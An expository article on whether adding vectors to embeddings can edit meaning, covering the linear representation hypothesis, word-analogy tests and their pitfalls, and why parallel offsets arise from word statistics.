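# Property directions in embedding spaces: whether vector arithmetic can edit meaning, and why it often fails

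## Embeddings, offsets and the case for editing by addition

An embedding is the list of numbers by which a trained neural network represents an input, such as a word, a photograph or a satellite image of a field. Its length is fixed for a given model, often at hundreds or thousands of numbers, and training tends to give similar lists to inputs that the model should treat alike. A list of *d* numbers is also a point in a space of *d* dimensions, so one can measure the distance between two embeddings, subtract one from the other, or add a vector to both. Vector arithmetic on embeddings is the attempt to edit meaning with these operations, for example by adding a vector for wetness to the embedding of a dry street to get the embedding of the same street in the rain.

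Editing by addition works very well in a few famous cases. In many others, the property hardly changes, other properties change too, or a vector estimated from examples of streets is useless for fields. The method relies on several assumptions that are easy to mistake for one, and an edit can fail if any of them is false.

### From an input to a vector and back

Researchers usually compare embeddings by the angle between them. The cosine similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is

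cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖*a*‖ is the length of *a*. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Length drops out: doubling every number in *a* leaves the cosine as it was. The usual justification, which the lecture notes *Vector Semantics and Embeddings* (2026) give too, is that direction matters more than magnitude for word meaning. Their illustration is "grape" and "raisin", with a cosine of about 0.95.

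Nearest-neighbour search uses such a measure to compare a query vector with every stored embedding, then returns the items with the highest similarity scores.

Adding two vectors produces another vector, so editing also requires a way to convert that vector back into something like a word or photograph. The simplest is nearest-neighbour search, which returns the item in a collection whose embedding is closest to the edited vector. This always gives a real item, but the collection may contain nothing suitable, and if the edit is too small, the search returns the original item.

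A decoder is a network trained to turn a vector into an image or text. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) mention in *Toy Models of Superposition* that researchers found vector arithmetic of this sort in generative adversarial networks, which are image generators trained against a second network that tries to tell their output from real pictures. A decoder will produce an output for any vector, including vectors unlike anything in its training data, but the output isn't guaranteed to make sense.

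A language model needs no separate decoder. It computes layer after layer of internal vectors, called activations, which are embeddings as well. One can add a vector at some layer and let the remaining layers run as usual, a technique called activation steering. At the last layer the remaining computation is short enough to write down. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write λ(*x*) for the final embedding of the text so far and γ(*y*) for a second vector that the model stores for each possible next word *y*. The probability of *y* is proportional to exp(λ(*x*) · γ(*y*)). Adding an edit vector *v* to λ(*x*) therefore multiplies the odds of "queen" against "king" by

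exp(*v* · (γ(queen) − γ(king))).

If the exponent is 2, the odds of "queen" against "king" increase by a factor of about 7.4. If *v* is perpendicular to γ(roi) − γ(king), the odds of "roi" against "king" don't change.

### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, and a model placed "man" at (1, 0), "woman" at (1, 1), "king" at (4, 0) and "queen" at (4, 1). The offset from man to woman, meaning the difference between their embeddings, is (0, 1). The offset from king to queen is also (0, 1). So

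king − man + woman = (4, 0) − (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (4, 1)

which is exactly queen. The four words are the corners of a parallelogram, here a rectangle, and the sum finds the missing corner. Described as an edit, (0, 1) is the vector one adds to "king" in order to change gender while the first number, a stand-in for royalty, stays at 4. Add only four tenths of it and the nearest word by straight-line distance is still "king".

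In real embeddings, no single coordinate stands for royalty or gender. Elhage and colleagues explain why we shouldn't expect one to in word vectors. If you apply a random invertible linear transformation to all the embeddings and undo it in the weights that come next, you get an identical model with completely different coordinates. Such a transformation preserves parallelograms but generally changes angles. For example, stretching the second axis of the example by a factor of three moves woman to (1, 3) and queen to (4, 3). King minus man plus woman is still queen, but the cosine between woman and king falls from 0.71 to 0.32.

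Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a constant offset requires no notion of angle. Researchers often support one with cosines, which do require it, so their evidence adds an assumption. Cosine also ignores length. In the toy example, "man" and "king" lie on the same axis, so their cosine is 1 and a search by cosine cannot tell them apart, though one vector is four times as long as the other.

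### The linear representation hypothesis

Mikolov, Yih and Zweig reported in 2013 that the offset between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the offset between those for "man" and "woman". The vectors came from a recurrent neural network, a kind of language model that processes text one word at a time. How often the offsets of other word pairs match this closely depends heavily on the test.

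Researchers later found similar structure in image and language models. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) recount Alain and Bengio's 2016 finding that simple linear classifiers could extract categories such as cats and dogs increasingly easily from deeper layers of image models. They also describe how later researchers changed the behaviour of language models by pushing their activations along chosen directions.

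Elhage and colleagues gave the general idea its current form. A feature, in their usage, is roughly a property of the input, though they admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to find. They call a representation linear if each feature *i* has its own direction *Wᵢ* and the activation is a weighted sum,

*x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …

where *xᵢ* is how strongly the feature is present. Features may still depend on the input in very complicated ways. Whether a photograph contains a dog is not a linear function of its pixels. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

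The claim that networks represent features as directions in this way is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers using the term in 2022, 11 in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

Much of that literature leaves open how many features the hypothesis covers. In *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguishes a weak version, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong version, in which all or the vast majority are. Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, considers the weak version well supported and the strong one much more speculative, because finding more linear features is poor evidence that there are no other kinds. Lee and colleagues go further and consider the strong version refuted, citing,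 among other cases, language models that represent the days of the week as a circle.

The weak version has the opposite problem. Lee and colleagues point out that almost nothing could refute it, because its defender can reply to any counterexample that this feature was not one of the "some". It is also too weak to be of much use for editing. Someone who wants to make the streets in a set of images wet needs to know whether wetness is a direction in this model, at this layer, for these images. The survey proposes that researchers specify these details whenever they claim that a property is a direction.

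### Estimating a direction

The best inputs for finding a property direction are matched pairs. The two inputs in a pair differ in one property and as little as possible in anything else. Park and colleagues use sentence openings such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Each pair gives one offset, and averaging the offsets from many pairs cancels some of what is peculiar to each pair.

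The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so one can get the same vector by subtracting the mean embedding of the examples without the property from the mean embedding of those with it. This method, called the difference of means, doesn't require pairs, but the two groups must be alike in other respects. If most of the wet streets in a collection were photographed at night, the vector will include darkness as well as wetness.

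Pairs of images that differ in only one property are rare. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026) observe in *Do vision models know that three is three?* that a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 also differ in style and stroke width. They therefore take equal numbers of embeddings of each digit and choose the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance, assuming that embeddings close together share most of their other properties. The average offset is the same for every one-to-one pairing, but the choice of pairing affects how closely the individual offsets agree with one another.

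A linear probe is trained on labelled examples to find weights *w* and a constant *b* such that *w* · *h* + *b* is positive for embeddings *h* that have the property and negative for the rest. The weights give a direction for reading out the property, which is generally not the vector one should add to change it.

A probe's accuracy can depend on how the researcher describes the property. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Nanda and co-authors on a network trained on move records of the board game Othello. Probes were right only 62 to 75% of the time when classifying a square's stone as black or white, but reached 99% when classifying it as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Both descriptions give the same information about the board, but only the second matched a direction in the network.

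### Three claims under one name

Yao and colleagues argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims. Park and colleagues had already distinguished three senses of "linear": offsets that share a direction, properties that a linear probe can measure, and properties that one can change by adding a vector. Sonthalia and colleagues draw the most useful division for editing. Here *e*(*x*) is the embedding of an input *x* that lacks the property, and *x*′ is the matched input that has it.

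A perfect linear probe is possible when the embeddings are linearly separable, meaning that some *w* and *b* exist such that *w* · *e*(*x*′) + *b* > 0 for every input with the property and *w* · *e*(*x*) + *b* < 0 for every input without it.

Parallel offsets are a condition on pairs. There is one vector *v* such that for every matched pair

*e*(*x*′) − *e*(*x*) = α*v*

where the number α may vary from pair to pair. Sonthalia and colleagues let α be any number. Park and colleagues insist that it be positive, and an editor has to side with them, because where α is negative adding *v* would move the item the wrong way.

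Equal offsets are stricter, with the variable length gone:

*e*(*x*′) − *e*(*x*) = *v* for every matched pair.

If this holds for every property, embeddings are sums. Start from an input with none of the properties, at the point *u*, and switch them on one at a time. Each switch adds that property's own offset, whatever is already on, so the end point is

*e*(*x*) = *u* + *z*₁*v*₁ + *z*₂*v*₂ + …

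with *zᵢ* equal to 1 for the properties that *x* has and 0 for the others. This condition is additive composition. It makes for great economy. Smith gives the example of coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes: a model that composes them needs six vectors, where one that stored every combination separately would need nine. The same form underlies recent theory. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) defines the hypothesis as *f*(*x*) = *Az*(*x*), where the columns of the matrix *A* are feature vectors and *z*(*x*) lists how much of each feature is present, with only a few entries above zero for any one input.

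Four invented items are enough to show that the three conditions come apart.

| | Separable, offsets not parallel | Parallel offsets of unequal length | Equal offsets, not separable |
|---|---|---|---|
| dry street | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| wet street | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| dry field | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | 2 |
| wet field | (2, 1) | (5, 3) | 3 |
| offset for the street | (3, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| offset for the field | (−3, 1) | (0, 3) | 1 |

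In the left-hand arrangement, a probe that calls an item wet if its second number exceeds one half classifies every item correctly. Yet the two offsets point in largely opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.8. Their average is (0, 1), and adding it to the dry street gives (0, 1). The probe classifies this result as wet, so the edit would count as a success if judged by the probe alone. However, the nearest item to the result is still the dry street, and the next nearest is the wet field.

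In the middle arrangement, the wetness direction is straight up, but the field's offset is three times as large as the street's. The average offset, (0, 2), is therefore too large for the street and too small for the field. Combining offsets also fails. Adding the street's wetness offset, (0, 1), and the offset from dry street to dry field, (5, 0), to the dry street gives (5, 1), but the wet field is at (5, 3).

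On the right, each embedding is a single number. Adding 1 always turns dry into wet, and adding 2 always turns a street into a field, so additive composition holds perfectly. But no cut-off on the line separates the wet embeddings (1 and 3) from the dry ones (0 and 2). An edit vector can therefore work perfectly for a property that no linear probe can detect. The example is partly contrived, because it fits two properties into one dimension, but Elhage and colleagues argue that real networks also store more features than they have dimensions, an arrangement they call superposition.

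Garg and colleagues compared how many dimensions a layer needs to store features with how many it needs for linear probes to read them. Suppose a layer must store *m* features as a sum of vectors, with at most *k* of them present in any one input. On the order of *k* log(*m*/*k*) dimensions are enough if any recovery method is allowed, but the number needed grows almost as fast as the square of *k* if linear probes must recover the features. In both cases, the layer can store far more features than it has dimensions, provided that few are present at a time.

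### The argument for editing, premise by premise

Someone who expects to edit any item by adding a single estimated vector for a property is relying on six premises.

1. A linear rule can read the property from the embedding.
2. Matched pairs that differ in the property have parallel offsets.
3. Moving an embedding along that offset changes the property and no other.
4. The same offset, in direction and in length, serves at every starting point.
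5. Adding the offsets of two properties changes both.
6. The resulting point is one that the search, the decoder or the rest of the model can use.

Linear readability is the easiest premise to check, since the test needs only a labelled collection and a standard classifier. Editing does not strictly depend on it, as the single-number example shows. A probe is still a sensible place to begin, because if it fails, the embedding may not contain the property at all.

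Parallel offsets describe inputs that already exist, whereas the third premise concerns an intervention. The intervention must produce a target effect, meaning a change in the intended property, without collateral change, meaning change in properties that were supposed to stay fixed. Parallel offsets do not guarantee the absence of collateral change. If puddles always appear with grey skies in the training pairs, the offsets may be closely parallel and still include the change in the sky.

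The fourth premise includes transfer, meaning that the direction also works on inputs unlike the pairs used to estimate it. The premise also specifies the step size, which parallel offsets do not determine.

If that premise held exactly for two properties, the fifth would follow from it. Adding the wetness offset to the embedding of a dry street would give the exact embedding of a wet street, which could then be the starting point for a second edit, such as changing day to night. Real edits only get close to their target, so the second edit starts from a point that is not the embedding of any real image, and any error in the second offset adds to the error in the first.

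The last premise is easy to overlook because it concerns what processes the vector after the edit. In the left-hand arrangement, the linear rule classified the point (0, 1) as wet, but the point was far from every wet item, so the search couldn't return a useful result. A decoder or the later layers of a language model would still produce an output, but training may never have prepared them for such an input.

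Some uses don't require every premise on the list. Someone who changes one property at a time doesn't need the fifth, and someone who works only with streets can accept a vector that fails on fields. Working out why an edit failed is harder. If a search for the wet version of a street returns the dry street again, the vector may point in the wrong direction or be too short for that street, or the collection may contain no picture of it in the rain.

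## What word analogies show about parallel offsets

The best-known evidence for parallel offsets is the word analogy test, which made "king − man + woman = queen" famous. But the test is an unreliable check of the second premise, because embeddings can score well on it when their offsets are far from parallel and badly when their offsets are quite regular.

### The test and its scores

An analogy question consists of two matched pairs with the last word missing. If *a* and *a*′ are "man" and "woman" and *b* is "king", the missing word *b*′ is "queen". A program adds the first pair's offset to *b* and searches the vocabulary for the word *x* with the largest value of

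cos(*x*, *b* + *a*′ − *a*).

In most published versions, the program also bars *a*, *a*′ and *b* from being the answer.

Mikolov and co-authors published the standard set of analogy questions, known as the Google set, in 2013. It has 19,544 questions in 14 categories, including capitals, plurals and comparatives. GloVe vectors, which are word embeddings learned from counts of which words occur near each other, do well on it. In *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* (2016), Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka trained GloVe vectors that reached 80.4% accuracy.

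The same vectors scored only 28.5% on the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS), which Gladkova and colleagues built to cover a wider range of relations. BATS has 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations. Ten relations are inflections ("student", "students"), ten are derived words ("same", "sameness"), ten are encyclopedic facts ("Athens", "Greece") and ten are lexicographic relations such as synonyms ("sofa", "couch"). Lee and colleagues describe a drop from 75% to under 30%, but the 75% is the score of GloVe vectors from a different training run.

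Part of the gap exists because the Google set is narrow. Questions about countries and their capitals make up 57% of its semantic questions, and word vectors are good at those. On BATS, accuracy reached 20% on only three of the ten kinds of derived word.

### Getting the answer without the offset

As Levy and Goldberg pointed out in 2014, the formula amounts to looking for a word that is similar to *b* and *a*′ but not to *a*. *b*′ can meet that description without *b*′ − *b* being parallel to *a*′ − *a*. If *b*′ is the closest word to *b*, the search will return *b*′ for almost any small offset from *b*.

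Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, measured how much this matters. Linzen used three sets of vectors from word2vec, a program that learns word embeddings by training a small network on which words appear near each other. Words counted as near if they were within two, five or ten words of each other, depending on the set.

When the three words in the question were allowed as answers, the nearest word to *b* + *a*′ − *a* was *b* itself in 93% of cases and *a*′ in another 5%, so the edit usually changed nothing. Linzen grants that a sensible person would also rule out those words. But a program with that rule built in gets credit for answers that the geometry alone doesn't give.

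Linzen then excluded the input words again and left out the offset. Returning the nearest permitted neighbour of *b* gave the right plural 70% of the time. Subtracting the offset instead of adding it, which should turn "banana" into something even less plural, still gave the right plural 45% of the time. The ordinary method beat these baselines in every category, so the offset does contribute something, but for plurals it added only about ten percentage points.

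Linzen found the same weakness by reversing the questions. If adding a vector leads from cities to their states, subtracting it should lead back just as reliably. But accuracy fell from 69% to 17% on US cities and from 90% to 53% on common capitals. Across the 14 categories, the changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.72 with the changes in the nearest-neighbour baseline.

The offsets from US cities to their states can't all be equal, because many cities share a state. If Chicago + *v* = Illinois and Springfield + *v* = Illinois, then Chicago and Springfield must have the same embedding. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, point out a similar obstacle for the relation "opposite of". The opposite of "possible" is "impossible" and the opposite of "impossible" is "possible", so *v* would have to equal −*v*, which is true only of the zero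 vector. Adding a fixed vector can perhaps make a word negative, but adding the same vector can't also turn negative words back into positive ones.

Overall scores can also rank embeddings in the wrong order. The word2vec vectors with the two-word window had the lowest accuracy of the three, at 53% against 60% and 58%. But they gave the best evidence of consistent offsets, because using the offset improved on the nearest-neighbour baseline by 42 points, more than for either of the others.

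### Why the starting word wins

The 93% figure is less mysterious after a little algebra. Suppose that all embeddings have length 1, and write *o*ₐ = *a*′ − *a* for the borrowed offset and *o*_b = *b*′ − *b* for the one that would have been correct. The right answer *b*′ is closer than *b* to the edited vector if

(*b* + *o*ₐ) · *b*′ > (*b* + *o*ₐ) · *b*.

Subtracting the right-hand side gives

(*b* + *o*ₐ) · *o*_b > 0.

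Since *b* · *o*_b = *b* · *b*′ − *b* · *b* = cos(*b*, *b*′) − 1, this is the same as

*o*ₐ · *o*_b > 1 − cos(*b*, *b*′).

Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020), in *Analogies minus analogy test*, derive this condition. For vectors of length 1, the right-hand side is half the squared length of *o*_b, so the borrowed offset has to carry *b* more than halfway along the line towards *b*′. If the two pairs are equally close, the offsets have the same length *L*, and the condition becomes

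*L*² cos(*o*ₐ, *o*_b) > *L*²/2.

The offsets must therefore have a cosine above 0.5, or an angle of less than 60 degrees between them. For example, if the two words in each pair have a cosine of 0.6, each offset has a squared length of 0.8, and the dot product of the two offsets must exceed 0.4. If the cosine between the offsets is 0.3, their dot product is only 0.24, and the search returns the starting word or another word that is even closer.

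Real offsets rarely come close to the threshold. Fournier and colleagues computed the average cosine between offsets of the same relation in word2vec vectors trained on Google News. It was 0.295 for inflections, 0.198 for encyclopedic facts, 0.156 for derived words and 0.031 for lexicographic relations. Some pairs score higher than these averages, which is why the analogy test sometimes succeeds even when the input words are allowed as answers.

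Rogers, Drozd and Li (2017) had offered a simpler explanation in *The (Too Many) Problems of Analogical Reasoning with Word Vectors*: the offset is usually too small to move *b* to a different word. Fournier and colleagues reject this because offsets have similar lengths, so if *b*'s own offset is long enough to reach *b*′, the borrowed one should be too. They also found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors. The edit moves the embedding a long way, but mostly in a direction where there are no words, so the nearest word is still the original one.

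Averaging the offsets of many pairs gives an estimate of a relation's edit vector. Suppose again that the offsets all have length *L*, and let *c* be the average cosine between two of them. Their average then has a length of about √*c* × *L*, and its cosine with the offset of a new pair is about √*c*. This cosine is about 0.54 for inflections (√0.295), just above the threshold of 0.5, but below 0.5 for the other three types.

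Averaging thus gives a better direction but a shorter vector. The average inflection offset, added without rescaling, moves a word only about 30% of the way to its target, no further than a single borrowed offset does on average. Rescaling it to length *L* moves the word 54% of the way. For any relation with a positive *c*, stretching the offset far enough would bring the result closer to the target than to the starting word, but some unrelated word might then be closer still.

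Ethayarajh (2019), in *Rotate King to get Queen*, tested average offsets on GloVe vectors. Adding the average offset for a relation mapped 78% of words to the right partner on average across the Google categories, but only 27% for currencies. These figures are generous because each offset was tested on the same word pairs used to compute it. Ethayarajh also fitted a rotation (allowing reflections) and a general linear map to imitate each average offset, which scored 76% and 80% respectively. Success at analogies therefore doesn't show that adding a vector is the only simple operation that fits the relation, or even the best one.

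### How the bar produced biased analogies

The rule about input words also affected the debate over gender stereotypes in word embeddings. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) used analogies to expose these stereotypes. Its questionnaire for human raters gave "doctor : man :: nurse : woman" as an example of a stereotype and "king : man :: queen : woman" as an example of an acceptable analogy.

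Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, noticed that the standard program cannot return "man is to doctor as woman is to doctor", because it bars the query's own words from the answer. On the Google News vectors, "he is to doctor as she is to" gave "nurse" with the bar and "doctor" without it. Removing the bar likewise changed "homemaker" to "computer programmer". It also cut accuracy on the Google set from 74% to 21%, so the high accuracy depends on the bar.

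However, if the search is allowed to return words from the question, an answer of "doctor" is poor evidence that the embedding is fair. Linzen found that the search tends to return the starting word for any question, and this happens whether or not the embedding is biased. Nissim and colleagues accept that embeddings contain human biases and argue only that analogies are a bad way to find them.

Nissim and colleagues also found that researchers had a lot of freedom in choosing what to report. One paper presented "warzone" as the completion of an analogy about Christians and Muslims, but when they reran the query, the word ranked 7,172nd on average.

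### Regularities that survive shuffling

The embeddings may still have parallel offsets even though the test is flawed. An average cosine of 0.295 between offsets is too low for the arithmetic to land closer to the correct word than to the starting word, but two unrelated directions in a 300-dimensional space usually have a cosine near zero. Fournier and colleagues therefore asked how much more parallel the offsets are than they would be if the relation had no consistent direction.

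Zero is the wrong baseline for the average cosine between a relation's offsets, which Fournier and colleagues call offset concentration. If all country names lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital will point roughly from one region to the other, including the offset from France to Beijing. Offset concentration can then be high without any link between a particular country and its own capital.

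Their control keeps the same words but shuffles which word is paired with which. They then calculate a pairing consistency score, the probability that two offsets from true pairs have a higher cosine than two offsets from shuffled pairs. A score of 0.5 means that the true offsets are no more parallel than the shuffled ones, and 1 means that they are always more parallel. The results for the word2vec vectors were as follows.

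| Type of relation | Offset concentration, true pairs | Offset concentration, shuffled pairs | Pairing consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflections | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derived words | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic facts | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
| Lexicographic relations | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

Inflections have a real common direction, and so do derived words to a lesser extent, even though derived words do badly on the ordinary test. For encyclopedic facts, most of the apparent parallelism remains after shuffling, so it reflects where the two groups of words lie. Pairing starting words with end words from a different encyclopedic relation gave an even higher concentration, 0.260.

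The control matters for the difference of means because that difference is the same for true and shuffled pairs. Adding the average capital minus the average country may well move "France" into the region of capitals, but a clear difference between the averages is not evidence that "France" will end up nearest to "Paris".

Pairing consistency can also reverse how two embeddings rank on the ordinary test. Numberbatch, a set of word vectors that incorporates a database of general knowledge, scored 36% on the ordinary test for inflections, while word2vec scored 69%. But Numberbatch had the higher pairing consistency, at 0.924 against 0.851.

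Even when a relation looks regular, its offsets can vary enough between word pairs to change the answer. Rogers and colleagues tried to get from "marry" to "remarry" using offsets from ten other verbs. The offset from "apply" to "reapply" gave the right answer, but the one from "invest" to "reinvest" gave "marries", the one from "discover" to "rediscover" gave "marrying", and the one from "acquire" to "reacquire" gave "fiancée". The prefix means much the same in each pair, but adding it changes how people use each verb in different ways, and the offsets include those differences.

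The information needed for the right answer may still be in the embedding. LRCos trains a classifier to recognise the target class, such as words for women, and then looks for a member of that class close to "king". Rogers and colleagues found that on BATS it did much better than adding an offset, and that removing the bar on returning the input words made almost no difference to it. So a property can be easy to detect even when adding an offset taken from other words fails to change it. LRCos also did worse, though, when the right answer was far from the starting word.

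### Newer embedding models

The single-word test is still hard for larger models. In *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era*, Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues (2025) ran BATS on 13 models with the input words excluded as answers. OpenAI's ada-002 embedding model scored 41% and Google's PaLM-based one 40%, not far ahead of GloVe at 35% and word2vec at 32%. The final activations of the language models Llama 2 and Llama 3 scored 14% and 5%.

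The Llama models may have such structure despite their scores, because training shapes a language model's final activation to predict the next word, and Mahajan and colleagues gave the models single words without context. When the researchers ignored closeness and chose the word whose offset from *b* was most nearly parallel to the borrowed one, every model did worse, and ada-002 fell from 41% to 23%. Levy and Goldberg had seen the same kind of failure with older embeddings in 2014, so much of the newer embeddings' success also depends on related words being close together.

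Feucht and colleagues found that irrelevant information can hide parallel offsets. An activation for the word "Athens" contains the word's spelling and capitalisation as well as its meaning. They multiplied Llama-2-7b's internal activations by a matrix built from 80 of the model's attention heads, which are components that copy information from one position in a text to another. They chose heads that specialise in copying the meanings of words.

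After this transformation, accuracy on analogies such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing rose from 47% to 80%. A matrix built from heads that copy exact spellings worked better for changes such as "code" to "coding". The candidate answers were only the words in the task, which makes the search much easier than one over a whole vocabulary. But the candidates included the input words, which made up many of the wrong answers.

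The same word pairs may have parallel offsets in one part of the space but not in the whole space. An editor who adds the full offset between two activations also adds differences in spelling and other irrelevant properties. Editors use their knowledge of the model's components to choose the matrix, and no single choice suits every property.

Language models can also answer analogies in words, which is a different ability. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, gave six models 846 analogy problems. Human raters scored the answers from five of the models higher than people's answers, by up to 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. The models' answers also formed better parallelograms, and better parallelograms predicted higher ratings. These results support the parallelogram as a description of good analogies, but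 they aren't evidence that the models' own activations have parallel offsets, because Liu and colleagues measured the parallelograms with GloVe vectors.

### Analogies between sentences

Sentences make better matched pairs than words do, because two sentences can differ in only one word. Zhu and de Melo (2020), in *Sentence Analogies*, turned pairs from the Google set into sentences such as "I've never been to Amman" and "I've never been to Jordan". They tested a range of sentence embeddings, both with the input sentences allowed as answers and with them excluded.

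Averaging the GloVe vectors of a sentence's words scored 82% with the bar and 41% without it. A version of Sentence-BERT, a network trained to give similar embeddings to sentences with similar meanings, scored 51% with the bar and 10% without it. Averaging does well because replacing one word in a sentence of *n* words changes the average by exactly 1/*n* of the offset between the old and new words. Any regularity in the word vectors therefore carries over to the sentence vectors, which isn't guaranteed when a network processes the words together.

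Negation was harder. The program was given a pair of sentences that differed in negation, then "There is no boy hitting the football", and had to choose "A boy is hitting the football" from a short list of candidates. The list also included "A boy is not hitting the football", which means the same as the starting sentence. The versions of Sentence-BERT based on BERT were right less than 1% of the time, and their most common error was choosing this kind of paraphrase. This is much the same problem as getting the starting word back in a word analogy, but excluding the starting sentence doesn't help when a paraphrase of it is available.

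More recent embedding models can do far better on a narrow task. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) tested models including Qwen3-Embedding, EmbeddingGemma and ModernBERT on sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef", using 77 occupations and five verbs. They allowed the input sentences as answers. In ModernBERT, the offsets between analogous pairs had an average cosine of 0.89. When the offsets are equally long, the correct answer needs a cosine above only 0.5 to beat the starting sentence.

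Zhang and McCoy reproduced most of the variation in these embeddings with a sum of three vectors, one for each combination of a word and its grammatical role. "Actor" therefore has different vectors as subject and as object. If two sentences differ only in their subject, subtracting one sum from the other cancels the verb and object vectors and leaves the same offset for every pair with the same two subjects. The offsets predicted this way had a cosine of 0.94 with the real ones.

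The task is easier than the word analogies in one important respect, because both pairs make the same substitution, such as "actor" to "linguist", and the offset never has to carry over to a different noun. In the analogies, "king" to "queen" and "man" to "woman" share a property but no words. A cosine of 0.89 is good evidence that ModernBERT treats a given substitution consistently across simple sentences, but it does not show whether one gender vector would work for every subject.

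## Why parallel offsets arise from training

Word2vec learns which words appear near each other, and a language model learns to predict the next word. Neither is trained to produce parallel offsets, yet the offsets for a property such as plurality point partly the same way. Researchers have traced this to the statistics of language, to the training procedure and to what a model needs to handle combinations it has never seen. Each argument implies exactly parallel offsets under ideal conditions. Real offsets are much less regular, so the conditions each argument assumes are as important as its conclusion.

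### Word statistics that multiply

If two words appeared in text independently of each other, the probability of finding them close together would be the product of their separate probabilities. The ratio

*M*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*, *j*) / (*P*(*i*) *P*(*j*))

measures how far words *i* and *j* depart from this. It is 2 if they appear together twice as often as chance would produce. Its logarithm is their pointwise mutual information (PMI). Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that word2vec's training reaches its optimum when the dot product of one word's vector and a second vector, which represents the other word as a neighbour, equals their PMI minus a constant. A set of word2vec embeddings is therefore roughly a compressed table of PMI values, and regularities in the table can carry over to the embeddings.

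Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, propose a simple model of that table. Each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not and female or not, and each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. Every attribute then contributes one factor to the ratio:

*M*(*i*, *j*) = *F*₁(*i*, *j*) × *F*₂(*i*, *j*) × …

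In the simplest version, the factor for attribute *k* is 1 + *sₖ* if the two words have the same value for that attribute and 1 − *sₖ* if they don't. Here *sₖ*, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the attribute's effect.

Suppose *s* is 0.6 for royalty and 0.2 for gender. "King" and "queen" are both royal but differ in gender, so their ratio is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. The full table follows.

| | man | woman | king | queen |
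|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| woman | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| king | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| queen | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

Logarithms turn products into sums, so the logarithm of each entry is a royalty term plus a gender term. Treat each row of logarithms as that word's embedding. Subtracting the row for "king" from the row for "queen" cancels the royalty terms, because both words are royal, and leaves

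queen − king = (−0.41, 0.41, −0.41, 0.41).

Woman minus man is exactly the same vector, so the four words form a parallelogram. Without the logarithm, the ratios don't form one. The two offsets are then (−0.16, 0.16, −0.64, 0.64) and (−0.64, 0.64, −0.16, 0.16), with a cosine of only 0.47, because royalty multiplies the effect of gender instead of adding to it.

Two numbers per word, rather than four, are enough for this table. If "king" is at (0.83, −0.45), "queen" at (0.83, 0.45), "man" at (−0.83, −0.45) and "woman" at (−0.83, 0.45), the dot products of these points reproduce every logarithm in the table, apart from a constant. The points form a rectangle that is longer in the royalty direction because royalty has a stronger effect than gender. If each word could have only one number, the best choice would be to keep royalty, and "king" and "queen" would have the same embedding.

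### When attributes interact

Two attributes interact if the effect of one depends on the other. Gender and royalty interact, for example, because "queen" appears in texts about bees much more often than "king" or "woman" does. Going from "king" to "queen" therefore changes the surrounding words in a way that going from "man" to "woman" doesn't.

In the table of logarithms, an interaction adds a term that depends on both attributes at once, and in the embeddings it adds a third coordinate. Suppose this coordinate is *h* for "queen" and "man" and −*h* for "king" and "woman", while the gender coordinate is *g* for the female words and −*g* for the male ones. The offset from king to queen is then (0, 2*g*, 2*h*) and the offset from man to woman is (0, 2*g*, −2*h*). Their cosine is

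(*g*² − *h*²) / (*g*² + *h*²).

It is 0.6 when *h* is half of *g* and zero when they are equal. A linear probe could still recover gender perfectly from the second coordinate.

Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that real vocabularies break their assumptions. Words such as "bank" have several meanings, and some attributes apply only to words that have another attribute.

### Four observations about analogies

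The attribute model accounts for four observations about word embeddings. One is that the strongest patterns in the table separate aspects of meaning, as Karkada and co-authors found in 2025. These patterns, called eigenvectors, are independent, and one can build an embedding with *K* dimensions by keeping the *K* that account for most of the table. In the attribute model with weak effects, the strength of a single attribute's pattern is proportional to the attribute's own strength, *sₖ*, while the strength of a pattern for an interaction between two attributes is proportional to the product of their strengths. In the example, these values are 0.6 for royalty, 0.2 for gender and 0.12 for their interaction, so the single attributes come first.

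Accuracy on analogies also rises as *K* increases and then levels off, because each added dimension lets the embedding distinguish another attribute until it can distinguish them all. In the noiseless model, a table of logarithms for *d* attributes has at most *d* + 1 patterns, however many words there are, so further dimensions add nothing.

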